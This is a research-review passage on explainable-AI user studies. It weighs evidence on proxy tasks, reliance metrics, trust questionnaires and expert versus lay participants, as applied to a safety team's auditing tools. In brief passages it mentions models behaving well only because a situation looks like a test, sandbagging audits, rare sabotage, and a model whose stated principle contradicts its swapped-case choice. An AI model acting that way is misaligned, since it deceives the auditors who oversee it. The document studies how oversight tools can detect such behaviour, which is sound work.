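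The proxy task missed a difference in accuracy between the explanations, but it didn't reverse their order as it did for preference. Participants got 64% correct with each explanation on the proxy task, while on the actual task accuracy differed only when the AI was wrong. That 15-point difference comes from 65 people and six AI errors, presumably three for each kind of explanation, so it amounts to less than half an answer per person.

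The critique also has the weakness it describes, since its experiments used crowdworkers, food pictures and a simulated AI. The experiments support the claim that a proxy task and an actual task can favour different explanations. Citing the critique to dismiss every prediction task given to professionals generalises much further than this evidence allows.

### Whether good predictors make good decisions

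A stronger test gives both tasks to the same people. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) did this with 1,250 crowdworkers, who estimated the prices of New York apartments. For each apartment, participants guessed what a model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Each participant saw a model with either two or eight features, and its formula was either visible or hidden. The two models predicted the same price as each other for nearly every apartment, so the groups differed only in what they could see of the model.

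People who saw the formula of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with its formula hidden, although following it would have made them more accurate. The model priced a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, and people who could see a formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, gave the same results.

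A prediction task may still reveal a confusing display, even when it can't identify the most useful one. People who saw the formula of the eight-feature model were the worst at guessing its predictions, and in both experiments they also made the least accurate price estimates of any group with a model. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back over the data, so it may not hold.

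One limitation is that participants always predicted the model's output before making their own decision, which may have made them pay more attention than they would at work. Attention mattered in later experiments. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before seeing the model, and those who then saw a formula corrected its mistakes better than participants in the first two experiments had. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the harm from seeing the formula almost disappeared.

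Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, studied another decision, choosing between models. They showed 796 crowdworkers explanations of two models that priced Airbnb listings and asked which would be more accurate. The number of features listed in the explanations, which ranged from 1 to 19, made no detectable difference to how well people chose, even though simplicity helps with prediction. This is indirect evidence, since no participant had to predict a model's output.

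The two abilities can come apart because the tasks reward different things:

Prediction score = P(guess = AI's answer)

Decision score = P(decision = truth)

A participant who notices that the AI has mistaken the plate of apples and beets for avocado and bacon should predict that the AI will answer "high fat" in the proxy task, and should answer "low fat" in the actual one. But a participant who knows that beets contain almost no fat can get the actual task right without understanding the AI. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), which argues for judging explanations by how much they could improve a particular decision, adds that a general statement of the AI's accuracy may help more than a detailed explanation. If the statement warns people that the AI is unreliable, they may make better use of knowledge the AI lacks.

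No one appears to have established when people who predict the AI well will also make good decisions. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, called for researchers to show that existing proxy tasks are linked to actual tasks or to design new ones with a verified link. The experiments above suggest that a good prediction score is weak evidence of good decisions, at least for lay people receiving advice.

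### A decision that stands in for another decision

Even when a study asks participants to make a decision, it may not be the decision that readers care about. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) wanted to help the people who assign reviewers to scientific papers. These people are hard to recruit, so the researchers gave 271 crowdworkers a proxy task. Each question showed a summary, three news articles and a matching model's score for each article, and participants had three minutes to choose the article that the summary described.

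On the hard questions, participants who saw only the scores chose correctly 46.6% of the time. Accuracy was 35.2% among those who also saw highlights from SHAP, a popular method that estimates how much each word raised or lowered the model's score. The best group, at 58.6%, saw highlights from a method the researchers designed for this task, which marked the sentences in each article closest in meaning to the summary. Most participants in every group with highlights found them helpful, including in groups that the highlights made less accurate.

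The design of the task explains much of this result, so it is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks. On the hard questions, the matching model was right a third of the time, no better than random guessing among three articles, so an explanation of its scores could hardly point to the right one. The researchers had also edited the summaries to include details that appeared only in the correct article, which suits a method that compares sentences. In practice, someone assigning reviewers may have several acceptable choices, need to pick more than one, and know things about the candidates that no document contains.

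The study therefore shows that explaining a poor model can hurt people who have to find a small matching detail. It gives much weaker evidence about peer review. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023), written by two of the researchers, acknowledges that they used proxy tasks and proxy users, but it also introduces paper matching for peer review as a concrete application where explanations don't help. It presents this result alongside a study of fraud analysts who reviewed real transactions, and a hurried reader could easily give the two results equal weight.

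### Prediction as an auditor's actual task

For a safety team, predicting the AI may be much closer to the real job than taking its advice. An auditor who clears a model is predicting how it will behave on untested inputs, rather than using its advice to judge something like the fat in a meal. The attention argument is also somewhat weaker for auditors, because they are paid to study the model, whereas a doctor or loan officer has other work to do and may only glance at an explanation.

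Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) defend prediction more generally in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They say that people understand a model's rules if they can use them to predict its output on new cases. In one of their experiments, crowdworkers studied a model that was meant to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Participants saw heatmaps while they learned and then had to predict the model's answers without them. This task is a small audit, since participants had to find a hidden rule and apply it.

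Participants who learned with Grad-CAM, the best heatmap method, were about a third more accurate than those who learned without heatmaps. But the result depended on the model and the images. When participants had to predict a model's mistakes on a varied set of photographs, none of the six heatmap methods helped, and Grad-CAM ranked last. A safety team would still need to check whether the hidden rule in a prediction experiment resembles the behaviour the team wants to find.

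The design of the prediction task also matters. In forward simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim first described it, participants see an explanation of the same case they have to predict, so the explanation often reveals the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this problem by explaining one set of cases and testing people on another. They also measured how well people could predict without explanations, and balanced the cases so that always giving the true answer would score only 50%.

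One study tested five explanation methods with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, using film reviews and income records. Few of the methods clearly helped. One that showed the most similar known case raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points in counterfactual simulation, where participants predict how the model will respond to an edited input. The same method lowered accuracy by 2.6 points in forward simulation, where they predict its response to a new input. The estimates are imprecise, so the true differences may be smaller, but a tool could plausibly help an auditor see what would change a known behaviour without helping them anticipate a new one. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict whether they would answer correctly.

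### Prediction tests with AI predictors

Recent experiments often use AI models as the predictors, which makes the tests cheap enough to run thousands of times. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 language models to answer a question and explain their answer. Five other models then predicted how the first would answer a similar question, with and without the explanation. The researchers scored each explanation by the share of the possible improvement that it delivered:

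Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the normalised gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%. The models' explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An auditor who believed the stated principle would have predicted the wrong action, and a test of whether the explanation sounded reasonable would have missed the problem.

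*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that a language model's explanations helped both human participants and AI judges predict its answers to follow-up questions. How much they helped depended on how the researchers had changed the questions and on the judge's ability. A weaker AI judge gained about 30 percentage points and a stronger one about 15, largely because the stronger judge already predicted well without help. Safety researchers may likewise gain less than crowdworkers from an explanation that tells them what they would have guessed anyway.

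The test in *Would this change your answer?* comes closest to an auditor's question because it concerns the causes of behaviour that nobody planted. The coding mistake caused by misleading names appeared in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". None of the three tools that read a model's internal activity helped agents predict the effects of such edits, as the previous section described.

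The researchers call even this test a proxy, since anyone with access to the model could make the edit and observe the result. Auditors need explanations most when no such check exists, such as when they want to know whether a model behaved well only because the situation looked like a test. The researchers argue that a tool that fails on checkable questions deserves less trust on uncheckable ones of the same form. That is reasonable, but it depends on how much the causes an edit can reveal overlap with the causes auditors care about.

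The study is also limited to behaviours that appeared in at least 30% of responses to a prompt. An explanation tool could do well on frequent odd behaviours and miss the rare sabotage that a safety team most needs to find.

AI predictors can also pass a prediction test without using the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers. On several datasets, the predictors matched more than 70% of the outputs when given only a description of the task and the names of the categories. They seemed mostly to solve the task themselves, and adding explanations changed their predictions little. When the researchers hid the category names, the highest score went to an "explanation" that only revealed which name belonged to which category and contained nothing about how the classifier worked.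 A high score on an automated test is therefore poor evidence that an explanation would help a person, unless researchers compare it with predictions made without the explanation and rule out such leaks.

### Matching the task to the claim

A safety team does several of these tasks in one audit, so the right comparison depends on which part of the audit a claim is about.

| Task in the experiment | What counts as correct | Closest part of an audit |
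|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | The model's output on a new input | Anticipating behaviour after release |
| Counterfactual simulation | The model's output on an edited input | Finding what causes a behaviour |
| Taking or rejecting advice | The truth about the case | Deciding whether to believe a tool's report |
| Choosing between models | Which model performs better | Deciding which model to release |

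The manager's claim that explanations make people follow wrong advice belongs in the third row. Buçinca and colleagues' warning about attention applies there, because an auditor with 2,000 conversations and an AI-written summary can choose how many to read. An experiment that forces participants to study every explanation would underestimate the risk that the auditor reads only the summary. If the manager wants to know whether a tool helps the team predict what a model will do, prediction experiments are better evidence than advice-taking ones. The meal experiments give little reason to dismiss them.

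## Checking the measure: trust ratings, reliance and comparison groups

The manager read a finding about behaviour: crowdworkers followed wrong advice more often when they saw explanations. Many studies instead ask participants how much they trust the AI, and readers can easily take the answers as evidence of reliance. So the manager also needs to check what the researchers measured and which groups they compared.

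### What a trust questionnaire records

A trust questionnaire records how much participants agree with statements such as "the artificial intelligence is dependable". *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires.

The most common trust questionnaire dates from 2000 and was written for automation in general. It has seven statements about trust and five about distrust. Researchers often reverse the distrust answers and average all twelve into one score. Scharowski and colleagues tested the questionnaire on 1,485 people and found that a single score fitted the answers poorly, while separate scores for trust and distrust fitted acceptably.

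The single score can make mixed feelings look like no opinion. On a seven-point scale, someone who strongly agrees with every statement about trust and every statement about distrust averages 4.5, close to the 4 of someone with no opinion. A safety researcher could easily have such mixed feelings, thinking a tool is usually right but still being wary of it. However, the participants in this test only watched other people's interactions with an AI, so the test can't show whether either score predicts what people do when they have to make a decision.

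Trust ratings may not reflect reliance. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. For example, someone sure of their own judgement may overrule a system they trust. In the meal experiments, people trusted the ingredient lists more and made more mistakes with them when the AI was wrong. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, found that people's trust in AI answers to their questions didn't always match the quality of the answers.

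Even "reliance" may refer to an attitude in a paper. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a dashboard with a chat interface for industrial tasks and reports "intended reliance", meaning participants' stated willingness to rely on the system in later tasks. The paper makes this clear, but someone who reads only a summary could miss it.

Trust ratings are still useful for some claims. If the manager wants to know whether the team will adopt a tool, its members' attitudes matter. But trust ratings are weak evidence about whether the team will believe the tool when it is wrong.

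### Reliance as a fraction

The main measures of reliance differ in which decisions they count and what they divide by.

| Measure | Decisions counted | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final answer matches the AI's | All cases |
| Switching | Person changes their first answer after seeing the advice | All cases |
| Overreliance | Person follows wrong advice | Cases with wrong advice |
| Underreliance | Person rejects correct advice | Cases with correct advice |
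| Relative AI reliance | Person switches to the AI's correct answer | Cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right |
| Relative self-reliance | Person keeps their own correct answer | Cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong |
| Accuracy | Final answer is correct | All cases |

Agreement and switching don't account for whether the advice was correct. Overreliance and underreliance do, but they can count coincidental agreement as reliance. Suppose an AI gives a participant wrong answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. Before seeing its advice, she had made the same mistake on 40 of them, and she gives up a correct answer on 10 of the other 60. Her overreliance is 50%, but the AI misled her on only 10 of the 60 questions where it could have, so her relative self-reliance is 83%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes more generally that researchers can't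 infer reliance from cases where the person and the AI already agreed.

For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), researchers wanted questions that participants couldn't answer from memory, so they tested 32 yes-or-no questions on 50 people who had no help and kept 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. On such questions, people who never saw the AI would probably "agree" with its wrong answers more than half the time. The raw rate of agreement therefore exaggerates the AI's influence. Comparing people who saw explanations with people who didn't is safer, because the same questions appeared with and without them.

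To tell whether advice changed people's answers or they would have given the same answers anyway, experimenters have to ask for an answer before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis' review did. But this changes the task, because people who have committed to an answer may stick to it, and many real decisions don't include a separate first answer. An auditor who opens an AI-written summary before reading any conversations has no first answer to defend, so a two-step experiment could underestimate how much the summary sways them.

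### How the AI's error rate changes the result

Accuracy looks like the measure that matters most, since it counts good decisions. However, it depends on how often the AI is right as well as on how people behave. For yes-or-no cases, where rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one:

Accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

Here a is the share of cases the AI gets right, c is the share of correct advice people follow, and w is the share of wrong advice they follow.

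In an invented example, people without explanations follow 85% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice. With explanations, they follow 95% and 70% respectively. If the AI is right 80% of the time, accuracy without explanations is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 80%. The other three figures come from the same formula.

| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 80% | 72.5% |
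| With explanations | 82% | 62.5% |

The same behaviour could therefore appear in one paper as a gain of 2 points and in another as a loss of 10. Explanations raise accuracy only if the AI is right often enough for the extra correct advice that people follow to outweigh the extra wrong advice:

a > (increase in w) / (increase in c + increase in w)

In the example this is 0.30 / 0.40, so explanations help when the AI is right more than 75% of the time and hurt when it is right less often.

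With the better AI, explanations raised accuracy even though they made people worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice. People were 45 percentage points more likely to follow correct advice than wrong advice without explanations, but only 25 points more likely with them. Accuracy rose only because people followed more of both kinds of advice, and most of the advice was correct. Schoeffer and colleagues show that accuracy can rise this way even when people can't tell correct advice from wrong advice at all. If the AI is right 70% of the time, people who follow 70% of its advice at random get 58% of cases right, while people who follow all of it get 70% right.

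Accuracy also counts all mistakes as equally bad. Out of 1,000 cases with the better AI, explanations lead people to accept 80 more correct answers and 60 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the explanations do net harm despite the higher accuracy. For example, a safety team may release a dangerous model if it believes a tool's false all-clear, but loses some time if it doubts a true one.

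The example assumes that people behave the same way whatever the AI's error rate. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to rely too much on very reliable systems and too little on unreliable ones, so researchers can't simply use the rates from one experiment to calculate the accuracy for another AI. The assumption is more plausible when people get no feedback, because they have little chance to learn how reliable the AI is. Safety teams often work without feedback.

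Many experimenters deliberately use an unreliable AI, since a nearly perfect one would give participants few mistakes to catch. This is a sensible way to study overreliance, but a reported loss of accuracy may then come from the error rate the experimenters chose. A reader should look for the two rates, c and w, as well as the accuracy.

### Telling good advice from bad

Another weakness of overreliance as a measure is that it depends on hindsight. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, a person is right 60% of the time, and nothing about a case shows which of them is right. The person's best policy is to follow the AI every time, but they would then follow all of its mistakes, and their measured overreliance would be 100%.

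Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, deal with this by comparing participants to an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They count only cases where the person and the AI disagree, and they divide the lost performance into two parts:

Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / Δ

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / Δ

R is the ideal decision-maker's score, Rₘ is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI as often as the participants did, and B is the participants' actual score. Δ is R minus the higher of the scores the AI and the person get alone. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

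Suppose the AI alone scores 80%, the person alone scores lower, R is 90%, Rₘ is 88% and B is 82%. The reliance loss is then 0.2 and the discrimination loss is 0.6. Warning these participants to follow the AI less would hardly help, because their main problem is that they can't spot its mistakes. Taking explanation tools away from the safety team, as the manager proposes, would also hardly help if the team's problem is discrimination and the tools are its only means of improving it.

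The method needs a record of what people would have decided alone. It also needs an estimate of the ideal score, which is hard to make when a team has examined only a few models.

### The 2026 experiment on false trust

A recent experiment on language models shows how much the choice of fraction matters. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high school graduates on Prolific to judge an AI's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Few participants could solve the problems unaided. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned $3 plus $0.25 for each correct judgement.

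There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's full reasoning trace (the text it writes before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

False trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

Overreliance has the same numerator, but its denominator is all the wrong answers, accepted or not.

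| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust compared with no explanation. By their definition, false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. Overreliance was higher only with one-sided arguments, by about 4 points. People who saw reasoning traces also told correct answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw arguments for and against, although they write that only arguments for and against really helped with this. Both groups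 were about 21 points more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one, compared with 6 points for people who saw no explanation.

None of these differences is well established. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a 4-point difference is about four answers, which could easily be chance. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests. The experiment gives some reason to study two-sided arguments further, but it is weak grounds for telling a safety team that reading a model's reasoning makes people gullible.

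False trust also depends on the AI's error rate, which was 50% here. If people still accepted 74% of correct answers and 58% of wrong ones, but the AI was right 95% of the time, false trust would fall from 44% to 4%.

Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how well they judged the answers. In 83% of cases, they said a one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for reasoning traces. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56% versus 67%).

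### When confidence is the outcome

Some claims can't be tested without self-reports. A trust rating is a stand-in for behaviour, but stated confidence is part of the outcome when the claim is that explanations make people overconfident. Counting decisions can't replace it, because two people can make the same decision with different degrees of certainty. Testing the claim also requires measuring accuracy. When explanations raise average confidence from 70% to 80%, people have become better calibrated if their accuracy rose from 60% to 80%, and more overconfident if it stayed at 60%.

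A common way to make the comparison is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

Calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Suppose someone gives 20 answers with 90% confidence and 20 with 60% confidence, and gets 12 right in each group. The gaps are 30 points and zero, so the calibration error is 15 points.

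Confidence can be well calibrated without being informative. Someone who says "55%" every time about an AI that is right 55% of the time has no calibration error, but can't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers measure this ability with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

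*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used both measures. The study asked 301 people on Prolific to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct, for 40 questions each. In the first experiment, people saw the model's ordinary explanations. Their estimates distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about the answers' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

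The second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. For one of the models, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.54 for the long explanations, 0.57 for the shortest). Since the model's answer to a question was the same at every length, the added confidence couldn't reflect greater accuracy. This is good evidence that length alone can inflate confidence, at least among people who know little about the subject.

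The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when its internal probability was low. In those cases, people's calibration and AUC both improved, but their own answers didn't. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but had no better one to replace it with. A safety researcher who doubts a tool's report can often investigate further, so better calibration might be more useful to a safety team than it was to these participants.

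This study used old models and deliberately mixed questions the models were sure about with ones they were unsure about, so the amount of overconfidence it found may not apply to current systems. The effect of length is more likely to carry over, because it depends on how people read.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. In its first study, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT's help and rated their confidence out of 7. Their confidence averaged 6.15 when they agreed with a wrong answer and 5.97 when they agreed with a correct one, but the 6.15 average comes from only nine answers. A rating out of 7 also doesn't correspond to a fixed probability, so it can show whether people are more confident when they are right, but not how overconfident they are. The same limits apply to the fraud analysts' confidence ratings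 in a later section.

### Comparison groups

Besides the people who see the AI's answer with a real explanation, an experiment may need up to three comparison groups.

| Missing group | What stays unknown |
|---|---|
| People working without AI | Whether the AI and its explanation together help at all |
| People who see the AI's answer alone | Whether the explanation adds anything to the answer |
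| People who see a placebo explanation | Whether the explanation's content matters, or only its presence |

Studies can also compare participants' scores with the AI's own score, which can be measured without participants. If people with explanations score lower than the AI alone, they would have done better by accepting all of its answers.

A well-known medical study, *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017), lacked the second group. The researchers built a system that predicts when a patient's blood oxygen will fall too low. They replayed records of real operations to five practising anaesthetists, who rated the risk in 198 cases before surgery and at 523 moments during it. For about half of the cases, each anaesthetist also saw the system's predicted risk and the factors behind it, such as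 a high body mass index or shallow breaths.

With the system's help, the anaesthetists' AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.76 for predictions before surgery and from 0.66 to 0.78 for predictions during surgery. But no anaesthetist saw the predicted risk without the reasons, so the study can't show which of the two helped. The system alone scored 0.83 and 0.81, so an anaesthetist who ignored the reasons and copied the predicted risk would have beaten the group's average. The reasons may have added to the improvement, made no difference, or even reduced it by giving the anaesthetists grounds to depart from the prediction. Lundberg and colleagues note that when the anaesthetists departed from it, they were more likely to be wrong than right.

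The study tested real professionals on real records, but that doesn't make up for the lack of a group given the AI's predictions without its reasons. Kraft and colleagues' sleep study included a condition with the AI's answers alone, so they could credit the reasons with part of the improvement. The anaesthesia study's significance tests also resampled moments in surgery and not anaesthetists, so they support conclusions about these five people more than about the profession. The reasons may be most useful for something other than prediction. An anaesthetist who learns that shallow breaths are raising the risk can adjust the ventilator, and the experiment didn't measure that benefit.

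Palod's experiment lacks the third group, which would have seen placebo explanations. Reasoning traces are long and look like expert working, and given Steyvers and colleagues' results on length, that alone might explain why people accepted more answers. A group that saw equally long traces from unrelated problems could have tested this, but only if the mismatch wasn't obvious. People who notice that an explanation is nonsense may stop trusting the AI altogether, and a real explanation would then look good only because the placebo had lowered trust.

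The comparison groups a study needs depend on the claim it tests. The manager claims that explanations lead people to follow wrong advice, so the experiment must include people who see the same advice without explanations. A placebo group, which sees explanations with random content, matters if the team is deciding whether to fix its tools or remove them. If random content is just as persuasive as real content, more faithful explanations won't by themselves stop people from believing wrong ones.

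## Checking the participants: crowdworkers, domain experts and AI specialists

The finding the manager read came from crowdworkers, as most XAI findings do, but the manager wants to apply it to specialists. A few research groups have tested lay people and professionals in the same project, which gives more direct evidence of how results change with the participants. The crowd result carried over fairly well in one of these comparisons, but in another the professionals reacted to explanations quite differently from lay people.

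### Factory workers and crowdworkers on the same task

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. They had 35 minutes to approve or reject the boards and could compare each one with a picture of a faultless board. All the workers saw an AI's quality score for each board, from 0 to 100, with a score below 90 suggesting a defect. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be.

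The researchers repeated this experiment with 288 Mechanical Turk crowdworkers. In a separate experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with a score and, for some of them, a heatmap.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, which for the circuit boards is the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. Someone who approved every board would be right 86% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

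| | Factory workers | Crowdworkers | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy with the score only | 88.6% | 81.4% | 79.1% |
| Balanced accuracy with a heatmap too | 96.3% | 87.6% | 83.8% |
| Balanced accuracy of the AI alone | 95.6% | 95.6% | 82.2% |
| Defects or lesions found with the score only | 82.0% | 66.4% | 90.4% |
| Defects or lesions found with a heatmap too | 93.0% | 77.7% | 90.4% |
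| Wrong advice overruled with the score only | 86.4% | 65.8% | 57.7% |
| Wrong advice overruled with a heatmap too | 96.9% | 79.1% | 50.8% |

On the circuit boards, heatmaps helped crowdworkers and factory workers by similar amounts. They raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points among crowdworkers and 7.7 points among factory workers, and the share of defects found by about 11 points in both groups. The similarity may be partly due to chance, because 48 factory workers are too few for a precise estimate. The true gain for factory workers could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points smaller to 7 points larger than the gain for crowdworkers.

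The comparison of effect sizes also depends on whether they are expressed in absolute or relative terms. Heatmaps removed about two thirds of the factory workers' errors but only a third of the crowdworkers', because the factory workers made fewer errors to begin with. A factory that used the crowdworkers' result to predict the percentage of errors heatmaps would remove would have predicted about half the actual figure.

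The comparison with the AI alone did not carry over between the two groups at all. Of the factory workers with heatmaps, 73% did better than the AI, while the average crowdworker with a heatmap scored 8 points below it. Someone with only the crowd data might have advised Siemens to let the AI inspect the boards by itself.

Agreement may also be better here than elsewhere. Senoner and colleagues chose circuit boards for the crowd experiment because anyone can compare a board with a picture of a faultless one. They judged this hardly possible with chest X-rays, because healthy chests can look very different from one another. Researchers can only give crowdworkers tasks they are able to do, so published comparisons probably favour tasks where professional knowledge matters least.

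### Why the radiologists differed

Heatmaps helped the radiologists too, but in a different way, by reducing false alarms. The reported averages imply that a typical radiologist wrongly flagged about 14 of the 43 healthy X-rays with the score alone and about 10 with a heatmap. The radiologists found the same share of lesions either way.

The radiologists also overruled less of the AI's wrong advice with heatmaps (50.8%) than without them (57.7%). This difference is weak evidence that explanations make experts overreliant. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for it, although they report one for the matching figures from the factory. The AI's accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays, so a gap of 7 points is about a third of one X-ray per radiologist. A rough calculation that treats every answer as independent suggests that a gap this large, in either direction,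 would arise by chance about one time in ten.

The positive results call for the same caution. Senoner and colleagues attribute the benefit of heatmaps to experts following correct advice more often and overruling wrong advice more often. Only the factory experiment supports the claim about wrong advice. In that experiment too, the AI was wrong on just five of 200 boards, so the increase in wrong advice overruled, from 86.4% to 96.9%, amounts to about half a board per worker. The increase is unlikely to be due to which workers happened to take part, but five other mistakes might have been harder to spot.

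Even if the radiologists' figure is real, it doesn't mean that heatmaps harmed their decisions. With heatmaps, they followed 9.7 points more of the correct advice and 6.9 points more of the wrong advice. By the formula in the previous section, that change improves plain accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 42% of the time, and this AI was right 90% of the time. The radiologists also remained about as good at telling correct advice from wrong advice. They were 30 points more likely to follow correct advice than wrong advice with the score alone, and 33 points with a heatmap.

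On wrong advice, the factory workers resembled the crowdworkers rather than the radiologists, which suggests that professional status doesn't decide how people use explanations. A likely reason is that the factory workers and crowdworkers could both check the heatmap. If it marks a spot on a circuit board, a glance at the faultless board shows whether a component is missing. If it marks a spot on an X-ray, the radiologist still has to decide whether the shadow there is a lesion. This explanation is only a guess, because the two experiments also differed in the accuracy of the AI, the time per image and the place where people worked. Still, it suggests that the manager would do better to ask whether the safety team can check their tools' output than whether they are experts. The investigators in the sandbagging audit, for example, couldn't be sure what their probes were detecting.

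### Physicians and lay people judging skin images

The largest comparison of lay people and professionals included prose explanations, which are closer to what safety teams read. Orson Xu of Columbia University and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Nearly 800 people took part, from lay people to primary care physicians, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI. Participants judged photographs of skin conditions with help from an AI, which gave its answer either alone or with one of three explanations: similar images, a heatmap, or reasons written by a language model.

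The written reasons had the largest effect on lay people. The reasons improved their accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1%, compared with 14.6% for those who saw only the AI's answer (DHInsights, *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?*, 2026). Lay people often became more confident in their answers whether or not the AI was right. They also found vague or generic reasons more convincing (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*).

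If these figures are percentage points, an AI that gives written reasons helps lay people only when it is right more than about 61% of the time. The AI in the study was accurate enough for lay people to benefit overall, but they benefited by deferring to it and would lose that gain with a less accurate system.

The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with written explanations and by 25.8% with the AI's answer alone. Zewe writes that the physicians performed best without explanations. That is true of the averages, but DHInsights adds that the difference was not statistically significant, so the study gives little reason to think that explanations made the physicians less accurate.

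The written reasons also improved the physicians' calibration, but not their accuracy. The same kind of explanation often made lay people more confident in wrong answers, while it helped physicians judge when to be cautious. A manager who relied on the lay result would have expected the opposite effect on physicians.

Medical training may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups did different tasks. Lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians gave a differential diagnosis, naming the diseases that could explain what they saw. A lay person who doubted the AI had only one other answer to choose, but a physician could consider several diseases. The tasks could have produced part of the contrast even if the same people had done both.

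In a smaller comparison that addresses this problem, the researchers gave the physicians' task to medical students, who have clinical knowledge but much less practice. Columbia DBMI reports that the students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the experienced physicians did. Because both groups did the same task, this is better evidence that experience protects people against wrong advice than the comparison with lay people is.

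Xu's explanation is that physicians already have a diagnosis in mind and use the AI's reasons to check it, whereas lay people use the reasons to form an opinion. Consistent with this, physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before making their own judgement became more likely to defer to it, especially when it came with written reasons. Their training hadn't changed, but they had lost the chance to form an independent view. A safety researcher who reads an automated auditor's report before reading any conversations loses the same chance.

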